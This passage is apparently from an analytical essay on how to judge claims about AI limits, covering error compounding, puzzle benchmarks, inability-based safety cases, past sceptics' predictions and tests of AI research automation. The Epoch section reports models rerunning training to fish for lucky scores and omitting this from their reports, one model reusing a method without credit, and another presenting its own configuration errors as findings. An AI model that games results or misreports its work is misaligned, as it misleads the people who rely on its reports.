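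A correction fixes a fault that exists regardless of how the systems perform. If the answer key is wrong for ten of the card problems, the judge should fix it even if this helps the side the judge disagrees with. A redefinition changes the claim because a system succeeded. People trying to refute a claim also redefine it, for example by counting a success with tools against a claim about models without tools.

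A few rules keep the two apart:

- List in advance the faults that remove a problem from the test, such as having no solution or having its answer on the internet.
- Let the person who rules on faults see the problems but not which systems solved them.
- Publish the original score next to the corrected one.
- Treat a revised claim as a new claim with its own deadline, and leave the old one on record as refuted.

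The last rule lets people change their minds honestly. A sceptic who learns from a failed prediction may well make a better claim, but the new claim has not yet passed any test.

### What no successes can show

Suppose that a system fails in all of 300 independent attempts. If its true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

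If a system fails all 300 attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1% per attempt. Any higher rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. For n failures in a row, the bound is approximately 3/n.

A 1% success rate is unsafe if someone can make many attempts. At that rate, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The table shows how likely someone who can make 1,000 attempts and recognise a success could still be to succeed after a run of failures in testing.

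| Failures in a row | Upper bound on success per attempt | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | Over 99.99% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

A tester would therefore need to see tens of thousands of failed attempts to rule out such an attacker with any confidence. This matters more for hacking than for laboratory work, because each laboratory attempt is slow.

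The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and its upper bound applies only to the conditions tested. If all 300 attempts used the same badly worded prompt, they share one cause of failure, and a better prompt might raise the success rate to 50%.

An average success rate of 1% can also describe different kinds of system. A system may have a 1% chance on every problem, so 1,000 attempts at any one of them will almost certainly include a success. Or it may always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest, so retrying a problem it has failed is useless, but someone with 1,000 possible targets would still expect about ten successes. Testers can distinguish these cases by making many attempts at each of many problems.

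### Small errors over long tasks

An argument by LeCun seems to turn small error rates into a fundamental limit. Each token a language model produces has some chance e of taking the answer off course. If the model can never recover, the chance that the answer is still right after n tokens is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate per token, this gives the earlier figure of 37% after 100 tokens, and about 0.004% after 1,000.

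The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair. If the system repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. More generally, a system that repairs a share d of its errors succeeds with probability (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ. This probability still falls towards zero as tasks get longer, but with d = 0.9 it takes about ten times as many steps to fall to 37%.

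Voting can correct far more than nine errors in ten. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested a voting system on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. For each move, the system ran a model several times, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and accepted a move once it led its rivals by a set number of votes. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

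Some arithmetic shows why this works. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time and there is only one wrong answer to choose. The wrong answer then gets four votes ahead with a probability of about (1/99)⁴, or once in 100 million moves, so a run of a million moves has a 99% chance of containing no error. The calculation fails if the votes tend to be wrong in the same way, because voting then confirms the mistake. Knowing what kind of mistake a model is making also helps. *LEAD* (2026), which studies recovery from errors in the same puzzle, has the model write down each move and the resulting position, so that the researchers can tell a bad choice of move from an error in tracking the position.

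Measurements of models working alone do not fit the simple formula well either. Raju and Netrapalli tested two Gemini models and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts, and found that errors at different steps seem to be related. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up until they cross a threshold, and only then does the model choose a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate r, and the other, q, is roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

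1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this with LeCun's formula. It sets r so that both give 37% at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 13% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.5% |

If Raju and Netrapalli are right, a model can look almost perfect on short tasks and then get worse quickly as tasks get longer, so testing it on short tasks gives little warning. Their formula matched most of their results but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The formula worked again once they made the model use one fixed method, which suggests the model had been switching methods as the numbers got longer. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) is closer to LeCun's view. DeepSeek-R1's error rate on a simple chain of deductions was below 1%, but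 it rose with the length of the chain, which the study attributes to multiplying errors.

The evaluation group METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 50% of software tasks that take a person about an hour, and 80% of those that take about 15 minutes. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, the second figure would be 19 minutes, so the simple formula is fairly close here. By February 2026 METR's estimate of the 50% length for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than ten hours, with a very wide margin of error because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model properly.

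This growth is the main problem for the compounding argument. Even if the formula were exactly right, a tenfold increase in length would mean that the effective error rate had fallen to a tenth of its earlier value. A fundamental limit requires a reason why that rate cannot fall below a particular value, and the formula doesn't give one.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers, drew wide press coverage for its finding that reasoning models fail completely on harder puzzles. The researchers used puzzles because they could make a puzzle longer without changing its rules and check every move with a program. The four puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, swapping two rows of coloured checkers, stacking blocks in a given order, and getting actors and their agents across a river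 in a small boat. In the river crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or nearly zero. As they approached that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

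With 25 samples analysed per model at each size, even a score of zero is compatible with a success rate of up to 11%. This uncertainty hardly affects the paper's description of these models, but it makes a score of zero weak evidence for a barrier.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply credited mostly to the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that much of the collapse came from the design of the test. A full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi would exceed the models' output limit, and in one replication a model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. River crossings with six or more pairs have no solution when the boat holds three people, so the test had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were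 right, though there were only a few trials.

The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues use only crossings with fewer than six pairs, and they note that models mostly fail starting at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. This is an honest correction, because the larger puzzles were faulty regardless of how the models had done. However, they describe the larger crossings as changing the structure of the puzzle and being less suitable for the test, when they could have said more directly that those crossings are impossible to solve.

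The output limit explains much less. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, but the models collapsed at eight or nine. Lawsen suggests that they stopped early to keep their answers short. But Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks the first wrong move typically comes at around move 40 of 255, and shortening an answer does not explain a wrong move. They also repeated the tests on DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and it still collapsed.

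Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found support for both sides. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer an obstacle, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. But on solvable river crossings, it got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

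Asking a model for a program tests something different from asking it for moves. Lawsen's result shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out for thousands of steps. Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to see what the student understands. That is reasonable if the question is how models reason. They also ask how a model that cannot follow steps reliably could be expected to write complex code. In a later experiment by Koplow and colleagues, models that almost always failed alone wrote code that almost always worked, which partly answers that question.

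A 2026 follow-up by Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six newer models on a larger set of nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Success again fell sharply as the puzzles got harder, but the difficulty at which it fell varied widely. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the problems overall, while nearly half of Kimi K2's attempts produced no usable answer. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube, but its success collapsed early on several other puzzles. The researchers gave the models no tools and used only one style of prompt, and they acknowledge that other prompts might move the thresholds.

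Utsho and colleagues reasoned that a model following a real procedure would get worse gradually, while one matching patterns would fail suddenly. The Tower of Hanoi can't distinguish the two, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that follows the right procedure with a constant 1% error per move would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine, which looks like sudden failure when plotted against the number of disks.

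A constant error rate doesn't fit all the Apple results either. If that rate put the typical first mistake at move 40, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. With ten disks it made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with 12 it failed before move 50. Noise that builds up with length might explain some of this, as might a model changing its method with the size of the puzzle. A tester could ask for the same 50 moves from puzzles of different sizes, with the method supplied. If errors depend only on the number of moves, they should be equally common at every size.

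### Why an inability argument expires

AI developers run similar tests for the narrower purpose of supporting a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The simplest kind rests on an inability argument, the claim that one particular model lacks a dangerous capability and so cannot cause the associated harm even if someone tries to misuse it.

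In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer first lists the ways the model could contribute to serious harm. It then chooses test tasks to stand in for each one, decides what tools and elicitation the testers will use, and shows that the model falls short on the tasks. The tasks should be easier than a real attack, so that any model capable of the attack would pass them. An inability argument therefore depends on the necessity premise as much as a limitation claim does.

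The argument needs no theory of why the model fails, so it is much easier to support than a limitation claim but covers only the model, tools and effort tested. A small change in these can make it false. In tests by Koplow and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded once in 100 attempts at a task with 255 terms. An argument that it could not do the task would have been well supported by that result, but would have stopped being true when somebody let the model run code.

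An argument that one model lacks a capability does not apply to its successor. Even if OpenAI's July 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were perfectly accurate, they would not have measured the abilities of Astra, which had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack by September. A long series of sound inability arguments, one for each generation, gives no reason to expect the next one to hold.

Developers can plan for this by stating when an argument stops being valid. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy called for a new assessment when a model became notably more capable, defined as equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective training computation, or when six months of elicitation improvements had accumulated. Developers can also require the model to fall well below the threshold, so that a moderately better prompt would not be enough to reach it.

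These precautions work only if the developer can act when the argument expires. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add restrictions or withdraw it. Once the company has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy and train it further, so the argument has to hold against every elicitation method people invent later.

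## What happened to earlier claims

In *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras blog, François Chollet, who created the widely used neural network library Keras, claimed that nobody could train a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) to read a new description of a software product and produce the code, even with millions of example descriptions and the code engineers had written for each. Chollet thought that programming, long-term planning and the scientific method were out of reach for such models, "no matter how much data you throw at them".

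Earlier claims about the limits of AI are useful because we can now see how they turned out. To judge one fairly, we need its original wording and date, the reason and conditions given with it, what happened, and how long that took. We also need to check whether the system that succeeded was the kind the claim was about.

### Writing software from a description

By March 2023 GPT-4 could turn a short description into a working web page or a simple game. By July 2026 CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, had put an app built by an AI agent into Apple's App Store, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). So Chollet's claim proved false within six years for simple programs and about nine for a complete app. It may still be true of the largest products, which take hundreds of engineers several years, but Chollet didn't restrict it to those.

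Chollet reasoned that each layer of a network applies a smooth geometric transformation to its input, so the whole network can only map inputs to outputs smoothly, and most programs don't work like that. For most tasks, Chollet thought, either no network of practical size could perform them, or training could not find the right network, or the data did not exist. Chollet was therefore describing limits on both what networks can represent and what they can learn.

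The argument depended on a model producing the whole program in one transformation, but a model can produce it one token at a time. The probabilities from each forward pass vary smoothly, but ordinary software then picks one definite token, and over thousands of passes the smoothness no longer matters much.

Chollet allowed that networks work well where examples are dense, but the claim was that no amount of data would be enough. The claim therefore can't be defended by saying that today's models have seen nearly all public code, so that any new program is close to something in their training data.

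GPT-4 belonged to the class Chollet named, because it was a deep network and wrote simple programs without running them. The agent that built the app belongs to a larger class, because it can test its code and fix what fails.

### Marcus's ten concerns

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was more cautious. His paper *Deep Learning* (2018) lists ten concerns, several of which begin with "Deep learning thus far". Most of the evidence was about the systems of the day. In one experiment, sixteen programs answered questions about passages, and their average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the passages. This was good evidence that those programs were superficial, but it showed little about later ones.

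Marcus wrote that deep learning "currently lacks a mechanism" for learning from a verbal definition. He defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, and pointed out that a reader can immediately say whether they have one. A little over two years later, in May 2020, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reported that GPT-3, a plain neural network with no tools, could use an invented word sensibly in a sentence after reading one definition.

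Marcus also cited a 2017 study by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, whose title described neural networks as "still not systematic after all these years". Their networks learned simple commands but failed to combine them in new ways. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on many small tasks in which word meanings kept changing, and it combined new words about as well as people did. By changing the training, they found that the earlier failure was a learning limit.

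Other concerns have lasted. Marcus called deep learning "data hungry", which is still true of training, even though a trained model can pick up a new word from one sentence. Marcus also complained that people could not see why a network gave an answer and could not fully trust it, and both complaints are still fair.

Gary Marcus's 2018 paper "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" makes only one real limitation claim, that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach artificial general intelligence. Marcus didn't say what would count as another technique. Developers have been supplementing deep learning for years if reinforcement learning or a program that runs code counts, but they mostly haven't if only hand-written rules inside the model count. People can therefore agree on the facts about current systems and still disagree about whether Marcus was right.

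### Five tasks and a bet

Marcus later made a prediction that was easier to check. In May 2022 Elon Musk said it would be surprising if artificial general intelligence had not arrived by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not arrive by then. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, proposed five tasks and predicted that AI would manage fewer than three of them by 2029. Musk did not take the bet.

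One critic, who had asked Marcus for concrete tasks, complained that most of these were vague and hard to judge, and that Marcus had given no probability for his prediction. The table shows how far the criticism is justified.

| Task for 2029 | Difficulty in judging it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain what is going on | How many questions, and how many mistakes? | Nobody has run an agreed test |
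| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it | The same | The same |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Fairly clear | Not done |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | Few human teams could do this | Depends on how strictly one reads "without bugs" |
| Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | "Any" covers some very long proofs | Done for many difficult proofs |

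The critic was right about the films and novels. But the tasks had a deadline and a standard for passing, which most claims about AI lack. The critic thought deep learning could probably do all of them with enough trial and error, even if 2029 was too soon, but gave no deadline or standard for passing.

In December 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include versions of most of the earlier ones. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage can expect to come out ahead only if the probability that AI succeeds is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

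Three of the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. If AI failed at these three, Marcus would win even if it did the other seven perfectly. Brundage could also win without refuting any claim that AI has a fundamental limitation, because "not by 2027" is a claim about how fast AI will progress.

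### The ARC tests

Chollet published the ARC test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. GPT-3 solved none of them, and Chollet argued that this was because language models recall patterns from training but cannot adapt to new problems. When Chollet and Mike Knoop launched a prize for the test in June 2024, they argued that larger models would not solve it and that the field needed new ideas.

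Six months later OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. Whether this refuted the claim depends on how one describes o3. It was a language model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Chollet called it a real advance and compared it to a search through possible programs, carried out in words. On that description, o3 was one of the new ideas he had asked for. But it was still a transformer that produced one token at a time, so anyone who had taken the claim to cover all such models was wrong.

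ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the prize, announced a harder version in March 2025 and a third version in March 2026. The third consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and scores depend on how few actions a system needs compared with people. The latest scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Test | Announced | Early scores | Time until a model passed 85% | Best score, 20 November 2026 |
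|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% | Five years | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 10% | At most 19 months | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | At most 0.5% | Just over five months | 100% |

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the early score on the third test came from Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra passed 85% in September. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, according to Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

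Much of the improvement came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model saved. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between actions. MINT Research reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had improved in much the same way on the public games, rising to 38.3% from the 13.3% it scored with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action.

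To keep harnesses fair, Chollet excluded software made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, and allowed general settings that any customer can use (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). This rule is sensible because someone with a harmful purpose can use those settings too.

The results also show that testing the wrong member of a class can mislead researchers. In October, Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A month later, Anthropic's largest model scored 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3. A researcher who could afford only small models might have wrongly concluded that language models cannot learn an unfamiliar game.

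Chollet's standard allows for a series of tests, because he had said that general intelligence would have arrived when nobody could find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each version kept its own name and record, though critics sometimes accuse him of moving the goalposts by publishing new ones. Under that standard, a low score on the next test would, by itself, be evidence of a present gap.

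### Original discoveries

Many people have claimed that language models can only rearrange what they have read. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a careful version of this claim in March 2025. He expected current methods to produce "yes-men on servers" and no Einsteins, because developers train and test models on questions with known answers, whereas a great scientist asks questions nobody else has thought of.

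For a while, the evidence against these claims was weak. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that chose a research idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a workshop. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so a typical human paper would also have passed.

The results in mathematics were much harder to dismiss. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems on which the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. One solution proves that "non-sofic" groups exist, which mathematicians had not known. These are, roughly, infinite systems of symmetries that no finite system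 approximates well. OpenAI says that its model produced the mathematical arguments and that people helped to write them up.

On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

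These results refute the claim that language models cannot find anything new. They don't quite refute Wolf's claim, since people had posed nearly all of these questions. The unit-distance result has led mathematicians to further discoveries, including a disproof of another well-known conjecture, but people worked out what to ask next.

This remaining gap does not protect against misuse, because an attacker already has a question, such as how to get into a particular network, and wants an answer.

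AI has not sped up every kind of discovery either. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, August 2026) compared rates of public discovery. Discovery had accelerated sharply for software flaws and somewhat for mathematics, but had shown no dramatic change for optimisations, such as faster ways to do a calculation. METR noted that companies might have undisclosed results. The mathematics figure also predates the October release.

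### The claims side by side

The table also includes the prediction about Winograd schemas by one of the panellists Yudkowsky questioned. The panellist was right, since the best programs still scored below 80% when the two years ended. By the summer of 2019 the best programs scored about 90%.

| Claim | Reason given | Conditions | Outcome | Time | Did the successful system belong to the class named? |
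|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist, reported 2017: no program will reach 80% on Winograd schemas | None reported | Within two years | Correct | Passed 80% in under three years | Yes, since any program counted |
| Chollet, 2017: no deep learning model can turn a product description into code | Networks only make smooth transformations | Methods of the time, any amount of data | False for small products | Six to nine years | Yes for simple programs, partly for whole apps |
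| Marcus, 2018: deep learning lacks a way to learn from definitions | It cannot represent abstract relationships | "Currently" | True then, no longer true | Just over two years | Yes |
| Marcus, 2018: deep learning needs other techniques to reach general intelligence | Ten weaknesses | None | Undecided | – | Depends on what counts as another technique |
| Marcus and Davis, 2022: AI will not do three of five tasks | No single reason | By 2029 | Open | – | Any AI system counts |
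| Chollet and Knoop, 2024: larger language models will not solve ARC | They recall and do not adapt | No new ideas | Disputed | Six months | Disputed |
| Marcus, 2024: AI will not do eight of ten tasks | No single reason | By the end of 2027 | Open | – | Any AI system counts |
| Wolf, 2025: current methods will not produce an Einstein | Training rewards known answers | If trends continue | New answers, but few new questions | 14 months | Yes |

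The claims with the clearest outcomes named a task and either a deadline or a type of system. The broadest claim, that deep learning needs other techniques, is no closer to being settled than it was in 2018.

### Work that AI still does badly

Some of the best evidence for sceptics comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In October 2026 it published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether AI could invent a training method. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips, without internet access. Each model had to find a new way of training language models that outperformed a strong existing method. Epoch then compared the improvement with that of SDPO, a recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

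On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from outside the rules, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Even this seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable's technique did not help.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. Fable described its reruns in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left out its own reruns.

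Newer models that had probably read the SDPO paper during training did better but did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but abandoned the attempt after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

The test lacks the kind of human baseline the previous section recommended. It compares each model with one successful paper, which most researchers trying to invent a training method with the same budget probably wouldn't match either. So the result shows that these models can't reliably produce a good new method, but it doesn't show how far behind a typical researcher they are.

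CRUX found a similar weakness in another way. It gave agents questions from unpublished research and asked the researchers to grade the results. MINT Research reports that the researchers rejected the agents' papers. CRUX's members had also recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder for them to reinterpret the outcome.

Epoch's other test used tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Graders marked each result against a list of what Epoch expects of an employee, and 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They point out that work which meets two-thirds of the requirements is still a failure, because somebody has to find and fix the rest.

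In a small experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

In November 2026, Hong tested six models, including the two newest, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of an outside contractor.

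Both studies are much better evidence of a present gap than of a fundamental limit. Neither gives a reason why further engineering would fail, and Owen and Bye describe progress as "exceptionally fast". When a member of Epoch's staff tried to automate his own job in February, the models failed every task. By October Epoch had partly automated one task, making basic charts, and the best average rose by 17 points within a month. Epoch removed the chart task from the test once models could do it. That is reasonable for a test of what remains, but it means models can keep failing every task on the test even as they improve.

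There is some evidence the other way. OpenAI's newer Astra had the same average as the one before it, so progress on benchmarks does not always carry over to this kind of work. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wants, and describes this as the return of a weakness people thought was gone. A fundamental limit would become more plausible if several generations of models from several companies stopped at the same level. One company's model over a few weeks is too little evidence, particularly when a rival's model improved.

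The Remote Labor Index, which covers a longer period, tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web design. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the AI succeeds only if its work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best system's success rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, from 2.5% of projects in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). Even so, the best system still failed on about five projects in six, so the 2025 claim that AI could not do most freelance work was still true in July 2026.

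The weaknesses that remain are getting harder to describe. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that the cause is no longer simple errors or hallucinations. This makes it harder for a sceptic to specify a task that the next model will fail.

### What the record can show

Limitation claims can seem to fail more often than they do, because people remember the failures better. A confident "never" followed by a success makes a good story, while a claim that still holds after ten years is rarely news. Suppose there were 100 claims, of which 30 have failed and 70 still stand. If people remember 80% of the failures and 10% of the others, they will remember 24 failures and 7 survivors, so 77% of the claims they remember will have failed, compared with 30% of all the claims. The claims in the table are not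 a random sample either, since people still quote them mostly because they are famous or because something happened to them.

A single success can refute a claim that AI will never do something, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. A list of such claims will therefore contain refuted and open ones but no confirmed ones, except for those with proofs, such as the claim that no program can solve the halting problem.

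Vague claims distort the record in the other direction. Marcus suspected in 2018 that deep learning was "approaching a wall", and nobody can show that it wasn't. A sceptic who makes only claims like that will never be proved wrong. Chollet looks worse than many sceptics partly because his claim about code was specific enough to test, and it failed.

Optimists have a selective record too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. Even when AI succeeded in mathematics in October, its solutions were easier to see than its failures. Fortnow notes that the system solved under 10% of the problems it received, so OpenAI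 must have given it more than 3,700 to get solutions to 372.

The record is more useful as evidence about the particular reasons given for each claim. Chollet's argument from smooth transformations implied that networks could not write programs, and they can, so any new claim that rests on it deserves little confidence. Its failure has no bearing on whether AI can cook in a stranger's kitchen, which may be difficult for different reasons. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on a test for robots on which the previous best was 20%, which is better evidence about cooking than any result from software.

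### "Networks alone were never enough"

Sceptics can answer much of this by saying that the recent successes come from networks with something added, such as a search through many attempts, a program that runs code, or a proof checker that rejects mistakes. If so, the successes confirm what Marcus and Chollet held all along. Chollet suggested in 2017 that computer programs would likely remedy the weaknesses of networks, and Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs to combine networks with explicit symbols and rules.

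The reply may well be right about how these systems work. Keeping the model's reasoning between actions raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%, and in experiments by Koplow and colleagues, models went from almost complete failure to almost complete success once they could run code. The reply fits OpenAI's ten mathematical results less well. The model found those arguments before turning them into computer-checked proofs, so the ideas can't have come from the checker, although similar checks may have helped in training.

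But the reply doesn't make anyone safer, because developers sell and attackers use the whole system. Suppose a government had accepted in 2018 that networks alone could never write complex software. To conclude that it needn't prepare for AI that finds and exploits software flaws, it would also have had to assume that the missing parts would be hard to add. That assumption would have been wrong because programming languages, files for storing notes and proof checkers already existed, and once language models were good enough to use them, connecting them took ordinary engineering.

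"Must be supplemented by other techniques" is a prediction about how powerful AI will arrive, and someone who believes it could still be very worried. Marcus told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI needed much stronger regulation. To draw reassurance from the reply, a sceptic has to name a part that is still missing, show that dangerous systems need it, and explain why nobody will be able to add it.

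## A worked example: the claim that AI cannot keep learning

"Language models cannot learn continually, so they will not become dangerous" is a good slogan to practise on, because many researchers believe something close to its first half. Continual learning means getting better through experience, as people do in a job, without losing older skills. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called language models' inability to do this a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Patel did not expect a solution within the next few years, but his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* predicts "actual AGI" in the next decade or two.

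### Why networks forget

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on something new can destroy what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they trained it to add two, it soon got the old sums wrong.

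A network with two weights can show why catastrophic forgetting happens. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights are 1, and it has correctly learned to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1). It then trains only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Only w₁ affects that answer, so training moves w₁ to 3, and the old example now gives 3 + 1 = 4. The weights 3 and −1 would get both examples right, and training does find them if the old example stays in the training data, a technique called replay. So, at least in this example, catastrophic forgetting is a limit on how the network learns, not on what it can represent.

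Large models forget too. *TFGN* (2026) describes models that start putting Chinese characters into ordinary prose after a period of training on Chinese, and JavaScript into mathematics after a period of training on JavaScript. A common measure of the damage is backward transfer. If aᵢ is the accuracy on task i just after learning it, bᵢ is the accuracy after all later training, and there are k old tasks, then

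backward transfer = (1/k) Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ).

A model that falls from 90% to 60% on one old task and from 80% to 70% on another has a backward transfer of −20 percentage points. *TFGN* proposes a network design meant to bring this close to zero without replay.

### Four ways to keep up with new experience

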